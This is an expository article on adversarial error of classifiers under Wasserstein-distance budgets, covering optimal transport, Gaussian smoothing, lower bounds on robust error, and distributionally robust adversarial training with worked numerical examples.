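# Wasserstein Constraints on Adversarial Perturbations and Expected Error under Gaussian Smoothing

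## Adversarial error, Wasserstein distance and Gaussian smoothing

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "stop sign". An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen to make the classifier return the wrong label. Usually, the adversary may move every input by up to the same fixed distance. A Wasserstein constraint instead bounds the distance between the distribution of inputs before the attack and the distribution after it, so the adversary may leave most inputs alone and move a few of them a long way. Gaussian smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to each input before classifying it. For classifiers with this defence, theorems limit the error rate that an adversary under a Wasserstein constraint can cause.

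Adversarial perturbations can be imperceptible or just easy to overlook. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, give the examples of imperceptible noise that makes a neural network mistake a panda for a gibbon, and stickers on a stop sign that any driver would still recognise. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, add voice commands that people cannot hear and eyeglasses designed to evade face recognition.

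### Expected adversarial error

Let x stand for an input, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. The clean distribution D is the distribution of pairs (x, y) before the adversary acts, and the perturbed distribution D̃ is the distribution of pairs afterwards. The adversary changes inputs and leaves labels as they are. A pointwise adversary may move every input by at most a fixed distance r, measured here as ordinary Euclidean length. The expected adversarial error under such an adversary is

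E [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. So the maximum is 1 if the ball of radius r around x contains a misclassified point, and the expectation is the share of the population for which this happens. The margin of a correctly classified input is its distance to the nearest input that f classifies differently. An input therefore counts towards the error if f misclassifies it or if its margin is at most r. For example, if f misclassifies 4% of clean inputs and another 10% have margins of at most r, the expected adversarial error is 14%.

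This formula compares f(x′) with the label of the original x, wherever x′ ends up. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) places this convention in the "corrupted-instance" family of definitions. The "error-region" definition instead compares f(x′) with the correct label at x′. Under the corrupted-instance convention, even the best possible classifier can have a positive adversarial error, and an error of zero requires the classes to lie at least 2r apart. The choice hardly matters for tiny perturbations, because faint noise doesn't change what a picture shows. It matters more when the adversary may move a few inputs very far, because if a picture has turned into a picture of something else, labeling it correctly counts as a mistake.

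Pydi and Jog also found that, for some classifiers, the set of inputs that an adversary can perturb into a mistake is so irregular that its probability is undefined in the standard (Borel) framework. Using the wider class of Lebesgue-measurable sets fixes this in Euclidean space, and the problem does not arise for classifiers used in practice.

### Couplings and Wasserstein distance

Limiting the adversary across a population requires a distance between distributions. The idea goes back to 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to move a collection of particles into a prescribed new arrangement with the smallest average displacement (Santambrogio, 2010, *Introduction to Optimal Transport Theory*). Monge looked for a map that gives each particle one destination. Leonid Kantorovich relaxed this in the 1940s by allowing a plan that records how much mass moves from each starting place to each destination,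 so mass that starts in one place can split up.

Such a plan is called a coupling. Formally, a coupling of distributions P and Q is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x on its own has distribution P and x′ on its own has distribution Q. Each coupling has a mean distance, a root-mean-square distance and a maximum distance between x and x′, and the three Wasserstein distances are the least values these can take:

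- W_1(P, Q) = the least E‖x − x′‖ over all couplings;
- W_2(P, Q) = the least √(E‖x − x′‖²) over all couplings;
- W_∞(P, Q) = the least maximum of ‖x − x′‖ over all couplings, ignoring pairs of total probability zero.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes W_1 as a measure of how much probability mass must move and how far. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) explains that Q is within ε of P in W_∞ if Q can be produced by moving points of P by at most ε. This is the pointwise adversary's constraint, applied to distributions.

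An example with three points shows how W_1, W_2 and W_∞ can differ. Suppose the clean inputs sit on a line at 0, 2 and 6, each with probability 1/3, and an adversary moves them to 0, 3 and 8. There are six ways to match old positions to new ones. Matching them in order gives moves of 0, 1 and 2, a total of 3, while the other five matchings have totals of 7, 9, 13, 15 and 15. A coupling that splits points is a weighted average of these six matchings, so its mean move cannot be lower than that of the best matching. Hence W_1 = 3/3 = 1. The in-order matching also has the smallest sum of squares and the smallest maximum, so W_2 = √((0 + 1 + 4)/3) ≈ 1.29 and W_∞ = 2.

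The table sets this attack beside two others with the same W_1. The last column anticipates a comparison made further on.

| New positions of 0, 2, 6 | Moves | W_1 | W_2 | W_∞ | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 3, 8 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1.29 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 0, 2, 9 | 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 1/3 |

The order W_1 ≤ W_2 ≤ W_∞, seen in every row, always holds. For any coupling, let d be the distance that a random piece of mass travels. The variance of d, E[d²] − (E[d])², cannot be negative, so the mean of d is at most its root mean square, which is in turn at most its maximum. The coupling that is best for W_2 therefore has a mean distance of at most W_2. Since W_1 is the least mean distance over all couplings, W_1 ≤ W_2. The same argument with the best coupling for W_∞ gives W_2 ≤ W_∞. All three belong to a family W_p, with one distance for each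 exponent p ≥ 1, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that W_p approaches W_∞ as p grows.

W_1, W_2 and W_∞ can differ greatly. Santambrogio considers distributions on only two points. If the points are 10 units apart and the share of mass at one of them rises from 50% to 51%, one hundredth of the mass has to move 10 units. Then W_1 = 0.1 and W_2 = √(0.01 × 100) = 1, but W_∞ = 10, the same as if half the mass had moved. On a bounded domain of diameter D, W_2 is at most √(D × W_1), and this example attains that bound.

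A distributional adversary may choose any perturbed distribution D̃ whose Wasserstein distance from D is at most a budget ε. The expected adversarial error is the largest probability of misclassification over all such D̃. (The budget is written ρ when the transport cost is squared distance.) Since W_1 ≤ W_∞, as just proved, every D̃ within a W_∞ budget of ε is also within a W_1 budget of ε, so the W_1 adversary has at least as many options as the pointwise one.

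An attack that sends each x to its own altered version defines a coupling between the original distribution D and the attacked distribution D̃. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses this coupling to bound W_1(D, D̃) by the average size of the perturbations, which can be computed from the attacked data. If that average is within the W_1 budget, the attack is too, so there is no need to find the best coupling.

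The phrase "Wasserstein adversarial example" also has a different meaning, in which the distance is measured between the pixels of an original image and those of its altered version, rather than between two distributions of inputs.

### Why a label change costs infinity

D and D̃ are distributions of labelled inputs, so a coupling between them moves pairs (x, y), and the distance between pairs must account for labels. Kumar and colleagues define the distance between (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) as ‖x₁ − x₂‖ when y₁ = y₂ and as infinity otherwise. A coupling that changes the label of any positive fraction of the mass, however small, therefore has an infinite mean distance, so if the Wasserstein distance is finite, some coupling preserves every label.

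Without the infinite label cost, the distance could be zero for a severe attack. Suppose that, of the earlier inputs at 0, 2 and 6, the one at 2 is a cat and the one at 6 is a dog, and the adversary swaps them. The same three positions are still occupied, so a Wasserstein distance that ignored labels would be zero, even though a classifier that was correct on both animals now misclassifies them. With the infinite label cost, the cat and the dog must each move 4 units, so W_1 = 8/3.

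The rule also fixes the proportion of each class, so if 30% of clean inputs are cats, 30% of perturbed inputs are cats. Kim and Kwon describe this as a ban on attacking the class distribution. Restricting label changes through the transport cost is common. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) lets the cost be infinite so that the adversary can change only an input's features, and the transport distance in *Adversarial flows* (2024) is finite only if nothing moves between labels. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) instead allows a finite cost, with a parameter γ that sets the cost of changing a label relative to changing a feature. This adversary can use part of its budget to change labels, which makes it better suited to modelling mistakes in the data than doctored inputs.

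### Why not a divergence?

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and total variation distance (TV) are two ways to compare distributions P and Q. The KL divergence of Q from P is the average of log(q/p) over draws from Q, where q and p are the probabilities that Q and P give to the point drawn. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Neither depends on how far apart the points are.

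This is a serious defect for perturbed data. In the first row of the table, every input has moved by 1, and no position is occupied both before and after. The event "the input is at 0, 2 or 6" has probability 1 under the clean distribution and 0 under the perturbed one, so TV takes its maximum value of 1. The KL divergence is infinite because it divides by a probability of zero. Both values would be the same if every input had moved by 0.001 or by 1,000, whereas W_1 would be 0.001 or 1,000. Further down the table, TV falls from 1 to 1/3 even though the largest single move triples, because TV depends on how many inputs have moved and not on how far.

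A budget in these units therefore describes the wrong adversary. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) shows that a KL ball of any finite size around a distribution excludes every distribution that puts mass where the original has none. If the clean distribution is a finite set of photographs, an adversary with a KL budget can change how often each photograph appears but cannot alter a single pixel. A TV budget of 0.1 is too loose, because it lets the adversary replace a tenth of the inputs with anything. Wasserstein metrics can compare distributions whose supports (the sets of points that carry their mass) do not overlap. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) names this as their advantage, and Kumar and colleagues choose W_1 for the same reason.

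The objection no longer applies once the distributions overlap. Adding Gaussian noise to two different inputs always produces overlapping distributions, and the total variation (TV) between them shrinks as the inputs get closer. TV is therefore useful for analysing a classifier that adds noise, even though it is a poor way to set the adversary's budget.

### Gaussian smoothing and its two classifiers

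Gaussian smoothing takes an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier, and gives it the input x + η instead of x. The noise η is drawn from N(0, σ²I), so each coordinate of the input (each pixel value, for an image) receives independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Two lines of work differ in the next step and therefore produce different classifiers.

The single-draw classifier adds noise once and returns f(x + η). Its answer is random, so the same photograph can get different labels. Its error on a pair (x, y) is therefore a probability, P(f(x + η) ≠ y), which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Kumar and colleagues study this version, which needs only one run of the base classifier per input.

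The majority-vote classifier g returns the label that f gives most often under the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define g(x) as the label c that maximizes P(f(x + η) = c). This classifier is deterministic, so it is either right or wrong on a given input-label pair. These probabilities cannot be computed exactly for a neural network, so in practice one estimates the vote from many noisy copies of the input. For each input, Cohen and colleagues obtain a certified radius, a distance within which the label g returns provably does not change.

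The errors of the single-draw classifier and the majority vote can differ widely in either direction, so a bound on one is not a bound on the other. In a problem with two labels, if f is right with probability 0.6 under the noise on 90% of inputs and with probability 0.4 on the other 10%, the single-draw classifier errs 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, while the majority vote errs on only 10% of inputs. If f is instead always right on 40% of inputs and right with probability 0.45 on the other 60%, the single-draw error is 0.6 × 0.55 = 33%, while the majority vote errs on 60% of inputs.

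For both classifiers, the adversary sees the input, and may know f and σ, but must choose x′ before fresh noise is drawn. For the single-draw classifier, a pointwise adversary therefore maximises P(f(x′ + η) ≠ y), an average over noise it has not seen. An adversary who could move after seeing the noise would be much stronger. Suppose f is correct only for values strictly between −1 and 1, the input is 0, σ = 1 and r = 1. If the adversary must move first, its best choice is to move the input to −1 or 1, and the noise then causes a mistake about 52% of the time. If the noise came first, the adversary could push the noisy value a further 1 away from 0 and cause a mistake every time.

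Testing a defence against known attacks cannot determine the expected adversarial error because, as Zhao points out, a failed attack may only mean that the search missed a better perturbation. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proved bound on the error that holds for every adversary within the budget.

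## What a Wasserstein budget lets an adversary do

The most damage an attack can do within a budget depends on which Wasserstein distance the budget limits. For the same ε, a W_∞ budget gives an adversary exactly the power of the pointwise adversary, while W_2 and W_1 budgets give more, often several times more.

### W_∞ and the pointwise adversary

For inputs with label y, let E be the set of points that the classifier labels as something else, and let E^ε be the set of points within ε of E. A pointwise adversary with radius ε can push an input into E exactly when the input starts in E^ε, so the error on this class is the probability that a clean input lies in E^ε. An adversary with a W_∞ budget of ε can choose any distribution that can be coupled to the clean one so that no input moves more than ε. Any mass that ends up in E must have started in E^ε, so this adversary cannot cause a larger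 error. It can cause the same error, because the pointwise attack is itself such a coupling.

Pydi and Jog prove this equality in Euclidean space when E is Lebesgue measurable. In other complete separable metric spaces, they require E to be a Borel set and the probabilities to extend to a somewhat larger family of sets, the universal completion. In the Borel case they also show that some worst-case attack sends each input to a single fixed destination, so the adversary gains nothing by picking destinations at random. In Euclidean space the equality also holds for any other Lebesgue-measurable loss. An earlier version, in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018), covers losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. Pydi (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, adds that if the classes have probability densities, it makes no difference whether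 the adversary may move an input by the full ε or only by less.

### Cheapest inputs first

A W_p budget with finite p limits an average: the mean of (distance moved)^p may be at most ε^p. To make the classifier err on an input with margin m, the adversary must move it by m, which costs m^p. Every new mistake is worth the same, whatever it costs. If an attack pays for an input with a large margin while an equally probable input with a smaller margin stays correct, the adversary can swap them and save money. The best attack therefore starts with the smallest margins and works upwards until the budget runs out. It moves every correctly classified input with a margin of at most some cut-off t, where

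E [ m^p · 1{m ≤ t} ] = ε^p,

and it leaves the rest alone. (Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong have m = 0 in this formula and cost nothing.) The dual formula used by Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, leads to the same kind of cut-off.

The adversary gains because inputs near the boundary need only small moves, which leaves more of the budget for inputs farther away. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives this explanation and presents attacks on image classifiers that exploit it. Loss functions that work well for pointwise attacks did worse here, because with them the attack keeps perturbing images the network already misclassifies. A loss that ignores those images was more effective.

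### The running example

A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so an input's margin is its perpendicular distance to that boundary. Suppose such a classifier is correct on all clean inputs and its margins are uniform on [0, 2.5], with density 1/2.5 = 0.4. The adversary has a budget of 0.1.

Under W_∞, the adversary can flip the inputs with margins of at most 0.1. Their share is 0.4 × 0.1 = 4.0%.

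With a W_2 budget of 0.1, the cut-off t solves ∫₀ᵗ 0.4m² dm = 0.4t³/3 = 0.1², which gives t ≈ 0.42. The error is 0.4t = (3 × 0.4² × 0.1²)^(1/3) ≈ 16.9%.

Under W_1, the cut-off t satisfies ∫₀ᵗ 0.4m dm = 0.4t²/2 = 0.1, so t ≈ 0.71. The error is 0.4t = √(2 × 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 28.3%.

The W_1 adversary thus leaves about 72% of inputs untouched and moves the others by 0.35 on average. The pointwise adversary can't concentrate its allowance this way. It may move each input by up to 0.1, but only 4% of inputs are worth moving, and those need an average move of 0.05. Its worst attack therefore moves inputs by 0.002 on average across the population, while the W_1 adversary can move them 50 times as far.

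| Budget | Error under W_∞ | Error under W_2 | Error under W_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.04% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 16.9% | 28.3% |
| 1 | 40% | 78.3% | 89.4% |

The adversary can have one budget for the whole population or a separate budget for each class. These are equivalent under W_∞, because a limit on the largest move applies to every class anyway, but they differ under W_1. Suppose half of the inputs belong to a class with the margins above, and the other half to a class whose margins are all 5. With a budget of 0.1 for each class, the adversary causes errors of 28.3% and 2%, or 15.1% overall. With a single budget of 0.1 for the population, it uses the whole budget on the first class and causes an overall error of 20%. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, an earlier paper by Pydi and Jog, uses separate budgets, so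 its numbers are for a slightly weaker adversary than one with a pooled budget.

### Why the error grows like √ε

Ten times the budget causes ten times the error in the W_∞ column but only √10 ≈ 3.2 times the error in the W_1 column, where the error starts out far higher. To flip a share q of the inputs, the W_1 adversary must overcome margins from 0 up to q/0.4, which average q/0.8. The first few flips use almost none of the budget, and each further one uses more than the last. The total budget used is the share times the average move, q²/0.8, so the error grows with the square root of the budget, q = √(0.8ε).

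The same reasoning applies to any classifier whose margins have density a > 0 near zero. For small budgets, the error rises by about √(2aε) under W_1. Under W_p the increase scales as ε^(p/(p+1)), so the exponent is 2/3 for W_2 and approaches 1 as p grows.

If no inputs lie near the boundary, the square-root law fails, but a W_1 adversary can still cause errors. If the margins in the example are shifted to [0.5, 3], a pointwise adversary with radius 0.1 causes no errors, but the error is 3.4% under W_2 and 14.6% under W_1. An input must now move at least 0.5 to be misclassified, so a W_1 budget of ε can cause an error of at most ε/0.5, which is linear in ε. A training method that clears a gap around the boundary can therefore prevent every error from a pointwise adversary and still leave the classifier exposed to an adversary who can concentrate the budget.

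If a loss changes by at most L per unit the input moves, a W_1 budget of ε can raise its mean by at most Lε. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* uses this to bound the lowest achievable risk. For small W_2 budgets, Bai and colleagues show that the rise is approximately ε times the root mean square size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Misclassification has no such L, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. Averaging over Gaussian noise makes the error change gradually, which is one reason to add the noise.

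### Limits that hold for every classifier

The running example fixes the classifier. A different one might have wider margins, but this can only help up to a limit. Suppose two classes, cats and dogs, are equally common and have input distributions p₀ and p₁. If a cat and a dog lie within 2ε of each other, a pointwise adversary can move both to the point halfway between them. The classifier gives that point a single label, so it gets one of the two animals wrong.

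Now pair all the cats with all the dogs, using a coupling of p₀ and p₁. In every pair within 2ε, at least one animal is lost. Let D_ε(p₀, p₁) be the smallest share of pairs more than 2ε apart that any coupling can achieve. This is an optimal transport cost in which a move costs 1 if it is longer than 2ε and nothing otherwise. The error of every classifier is then at least ½(1 − D_ε), and *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* proves that this bound is exact:

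lowest adversarial error = ½ (1 − D_ε(p₀, p₁)).

When ε = 0, D_ε is the total variation distance and the formula gives the lowest error possible without an adversary. The formula gives an error of 50%, no better than guessing, exactly when W_∞(p₀, p₁) ≤ 2ε.

For two Gaussian classes the formula has a closed form. Let the classes be N(μ₀, s²I) and N(μ₁, s²I), with means a distance Δ apart. (Here s is the spread of the data, not of any noise added as a defence.) The best coupling shifts as much of the first class as possible by 2ε towards the second. After the shift the means are Δ − 2ε apart, and the two bell curves overlap in a share 2Q((Δ/2 − ε)/s), where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Hence D_ε is 1 minus this overlap, and

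lowest adversarial error = Q((Δ/2 − ε)/s), for ε < Δ/2.

With Δ = 4 and s = 1, this comes to 2.3% without an adversary, 6.7% for ε = 0.5 and 15.9% for ε = 1. The best classifier puts its boundary midway between the means for every ε below 2. Once ε reaches 2, no classifier does better than always giving the same label.

These lower limits on error also apply to W_1 and W_2 adversaries with the same budget, because they are at least as strong, but the actual error can be much higher. At ε = 0.1, the midway classifier has an error of 2.9% against a pointwise adversary. Moving the points nearest the decision boundary first raises this to 8.4% under W_2 and 17.4% under W_1.

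A second example shows that choosing another classifier cannot always close the gap. Let one class be uniform on [0, 1] and let every input of the other be 0, with a budget of 1/4 for each class. Half of the first class lies within 2ε = 1/2 of the second, so the lowest error against a pointwise adversary is 25%. A W_1 adversary can halve every value in the first class and spread the second uniformly over [0, 1/2], moving each class by an average of 1/4. The classes become identical, and every classifier errs half the time. This example comes from *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, which uses a budget of 3/4, but at that budget the pointwise adversary can already force an error of 50%. That paper left open whether some transport cost similar to D_ε gives the exact limit for W_1 or W_2 adversaries.

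Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, had already derived the two-class formula in a more general form. They give each input a set of allowed perturbations, which need not be a ball, and call two inputs confusable if their sets overlap. Pydi and Jog later extended the formula to classes of unequal size. They also proved that, in Euclidean space, an adversary who must commit to the perturbed distributions before seeing the classifier can force as large an error on the best classifier as an adversary who sees the classifier first.

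Bhagoji and colleagues computed the limit for three sets of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, marked every pair more than 2ε apart, and used a matching algorithm to find the pairing with the fewest marked pairs. Networks trained to resist attacks did worse than the limit, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Beyond a Euclidean radius of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10, training no longer converged. CIFAR-10 was the hardest for the networks, even though an adversary would need the largest radius to make its two classes indistinguishable. The distance between the classes therefore does not explain why the network failed there.

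A limit of zero on a sample is weak evidence that a robust classifier exists, because a few thousand images in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always far apart. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* finds a limit of zero for images from two CIFAR-10 classes at a Euclidean radius of 3. If each image is replaced by a Gaussian cloud whose standard deviation is half the mean distance between images of the two classes, the limit rises to at least 25%. That figure applies to the blurred data, not to photographs, but it shows how much the limit depends on what lies between the sampled points. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives further limits from optimal transport and uses them to suggest ordinary training on adversarially altered data instead of adversarial training on unaltered data.

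### Clean error against adversarial error

A model with the lowest achievable adversarial error may have higher error on clean inputs. Mehrabi and colleagues studied this trade-off for a W_2 adversary, assuming unlimited training data to rule out small samples as the cause. They found the trade-off in linear regression, in classifying two Gaussian classes, and in a two-layer network with random first-layer weights. Widening the network from 250 to 1,000 units lowered both kinds of error but did not remove the trade-off.

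Linear regression shows the cause most clearly. If a model predicts y as θ·x and has a mean squared error of S on clean data, its worst mean squared error within a W_2 budget of ε is

(√S + ε‖θ‖)².

Larger coefficients may fit the data better, but they amplify any change to the input. Suppose y = x + noise, where x and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1, and let ε = 0.5. The true coefficient, θ = 1, has a clean error of 1 and an adversarial error of 2.25. Halving θ raises the clean error to 1.25 and lowers the adversarial error to 1.87.

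A linear classifier cannot gain in this way, since halving all its coefficients leaves every label unchanged. Only the direction of its boundary matters. For Gaussian classes with identity covariance and an adversary who pays for Euclidean distance, Mehrabi and colleagues found that the same direction is best for both errors, and the trade-off disappears. It returns if the adversary's distance does not match the shape of the data. Bhagoji and colleagues found the same for pointwise adversaries. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the adversary can erase every feature whose class means lie close enough to zero, and the best classifier has to stop relying on those features even though they help on clean inputs. (Mehrabi and colleagues draw their trade-off curves for classification by minimising weighted sums of the two errors, on the grounds that misclassification loss is convex.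 It is not, so the curves may omit some of the best models, but the Euclidean result does not depend on this step.)

Image classifiers can become more resistant to distributional attacks without losing their resistance to pointwise ones. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* by taking classifiers that others had trained to resist pointwise attacks and training them further against distributional attacks. The gains were smaller for models whose original training had used 20 to 100 million synthetic images.

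### When is an average budget realistic?

An average budget fits an attacker who controls many inputs and is constrained by the total change across them. An example is a spammer who rewrites thousands of messages, where every edit makes a message less effective as an advertisement. The spammer would make small edits to messages that almost pass the filter, make larger edits to some others, and give up on the rest. An average budget also fits cases where the defender watches for drift in the average input and would not notice a few large changes.

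A Wasserstein budget can also describe changes that nobody intends, such as fog that ruins some photographs and leaves most of them clear. Bai and colleagues (2023) connect Wasserstein budgets with this kind of shift, and more broadly with doubt about whether a dataset adequately describes the world. A W_∞ budget can be useless for representing that doubt. If the true distribution has no bounded range, some of its mass lies more than ε from every point in a finite sample, however large ε is. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* notes that no W_∞ ball around the sample then contains the true distribution.

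A Wasserstein budget is a poor model of attacks that happen separately. Someone who puts stickers on one stop sign cannot use the budget left over from signs nobody touched. Bhagoji and colleagues defend limits on each input because they match current practice, and Bai and colleagues report that even papers that used Wasserstein budgets to motivate a training method tested the result with pointwise attacks.

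In the running example, the attacker needs to know only the margin of each input as it arrives and the cut-off of 0.71, which could be estimated from a sample of past inputs. Margins are much harder to find for a neural network. The example therefore only partly answers another objection, that the worst case demands too much knowledge, since Bai and colleagues assume an attacker who knows both the network and the data distribution perfectly.

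The size of individual moves is a more serious problem. The worst W_1 attack in the running example moves some inputs by 0.71, seven times the pointwise limit. Suppose people would notice any move longer than 0.3. An attacker who must keep every move to at most 0.3 and stay within the W_1 budget can flip only the inputs with margins of at most 0.3, which gives an error of 12%. The average move is then 0.018, which leaves more than four fifths of the budget unused. The upper bound of 28.3% still holds for this attacker, but the limit on each input determines the actual error.

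## Finding and training against the worst-case distribution

The attack that moves the inputs with the smallest margins first needs the margin of every input, which is hard to find for a neural network. Training also minimises a loss rather than the number of mistakes. A common choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Training against a distributional adversary therefore requires finding the largest expected loss over all distributions within the budget. A duality theorem turns this into a separate, much smaller search for each input.

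### One search per input

Let ℓ(x) be the loss at x with the label held fixed, and let c(x, x₀) be the cost of moving a clean input x₀ to x. The budget ρ limits the mean cost. The theorem states that

worst expected loss within budget ρ = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E [ max over x of ( ℓ(x) − γ c(x, x₀) ) ] },

where the expectation runs over clean inputs x₀. For a W_1 budget of ε, the cost is distance and ρ = ε. For a W_2 budget of ε, the cost is squared distance and ρ = ε².

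The number γ is a penalty per unit of transport cost. The inner part of the formula sets no limit on transport cost, and the adversary moves each input to the point where the loss minus the penalty is highest. The best move for one photograph therefore no longer depends on what happens to the others. A larger γ leads to smaller moves. At the γ that minimises the whole expression, the transport cost normally equals the limit ρ exactly, and γ is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises as ρ increases.

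In the running example, the margins are uniform on [0, 2.5], the W_1 budget is 0.1, and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Flipping an input with margin m raises the loss by 1 and incurs a penalty of γm, so the adversary flips every input with a margin below 1/γ. The average net gain is ∫₀^(1/γ) 0.4(1 − γm) dm = 0.2/γ, so by the theorem the worst error is the minimum of 0.1γ + 0.2/γ over γ. This minimum is 28.3%, at γ = √2 ≈ 1.41. Both the error and the cut-off, 1/γ ≈ 0.71, match the earlier results. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.101 would add about 1.41 × 0.001, or 0.14 percentage points, to the error.

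Any γ ≥ 0 gives a valid upper bound, even if it is poorly chosen. In the example, γ = 1 and γ = 2 both give 30%. To see why the bound always holds, take any attack within the budget. The mean of c(x, x₀) over its moves is at most ρ, so adding γ × (ρ − mean of c(x, x₀)) to the expected loss cannot decrease it. The result equals γρ plus the mean of ℓ(x) − γc(x, x₀) over the attack's moves. For each input x₀, ℓ(x) − γc(x, x₀) is at most its maximum over x, and substituting that maximum gives the upper bound.

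Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that some penalty γ per unit of budget gives the exact worst-case loss. Their proof uses the curve of worst expected loss against budget. The curve is concave because an adversary with the average of two budgets can toss a coin for each input to choose between the best attacks for those budgets, and so cause at least the average of the two losses. At any positive budget, the height of a concave curve equals the smallest height, at that budget, of any line that lies on or above the whole curve. The lowest such line with slope γ meets the vertical axis at the largest value of (worst loss − γ × budget) over all budgets. Finding that value is the adversary's problem with a penalty instead of a budget, which splits into one search per input.

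The proof works for any loss and any transport cost, including an infinite cost for changing a label, as long as one can swap the maximum and the expectation. Zhang and colleagues show that this condition is also necessary. Earlier proofs needed heavier mathematics or stronger assumptions, such as a finite dataset or a continuous cost. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* gives a different proof that constructs distributions as close as desired to the worst case.

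The formula can fail when the budget is zero. If every clean input is at 0 and the classifier is wrong everywhere except at 0, the error is 0% without an adversary and 100% for any positive budget. The right-hand side of the formula gives 100% even when the budget is zero.

### Training at a fixed price

Two difficulties remain for a neural network. The loss may have many peaks, so the search for the best move can end at the wrong one, and the right price changes whenever the network's parameters change. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi deal with both by choosing a high price in advance and keeping it. They then look for the network parameters θ that minimise

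E [ max over x of ( ℓ(θ; x) − γ‖x − x₀‖² ) ].

A large γ removes the extra peaks if the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards by at most L in any direction. The penalty γ‖x − x₀‖² curves upwards by 2γ in every direction, so if 2γ exceeds L, the loss minus the penalty curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak. For example, if the loss is sin x and the clean input is 0, then sin x − x² has one peak, while sin x − 0.05x² has several. The paper states the condition as γ ≥ L, for any penalty that curves upwards by at least γ.

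The training loop has three steps:

1. Draw a labelled input from the training data.
2. Starting from the clean input, climb towards the peak of the loss minus the penalty by gradient ascent. The experiments used 15 steps.
3. Adjust θ by a gradient step that lowers the loss at the perturbed input.

The last step treats the perturbed input as fixed, although it depends on θ. This is valid because the perturbed input maximizes the loss minus the penalty for perturbation. Shifting it slightly has no first-order effect on that maximum, so only the direct effect of θ counts. When the penalty is large enough, the loop converges towards a stationary point, where the gradient of the objective is zero. The average squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, apart from a fixed error if step 2 stops short of the maximum. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about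 the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

At the peak, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, so an input moves by ‖∇ℓ‖/(2γ), where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss at the perturbed input. Inputs with steeper losses move further. A penalty weight γ large enough to remove the extra peaks also keeps the moves short, so the method handles only small perturbations.

### The certificate and its error term

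Because every price gives an upper bound, the trained network comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of n training examples,

worst expected loss within ρ ≤ γρ + average over the training data of max ( ℓ(θ; x) − γ‖x − x₀‖² ) + error term.

The left side concerns the whole population, and the inequality holds for every θ, ρ and γ at once. It is tightest when ρ equals the mean squared distance the inputs moved in the training data. At that budget, the first two terms on the right add up to exactly the worst loss on the training data.

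The error term accounts for the difference between the sample and the population. For a network with d parameters it is of order √(d/n), up to factors that depend on the range of the loss and the parameters. With a million parameters and 60,000 training images, √(d/n) is about 4, so the bound is uninformative for a loss that ranges from 0 to 1. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too large for security-critical uses. They also give a version for the test set that has no error term, but it limits only the damage to those test examples.

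The guarantee bounds the mean loss, not the error rate. For cross-entropy, though, a bound on the loss also limits the error rate. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the certified mean loss is 0.2, the error rate is at most 0.2/0.69 ≈ 29%. This bound is often loose, because correct answers with low confidence also add to the loss.

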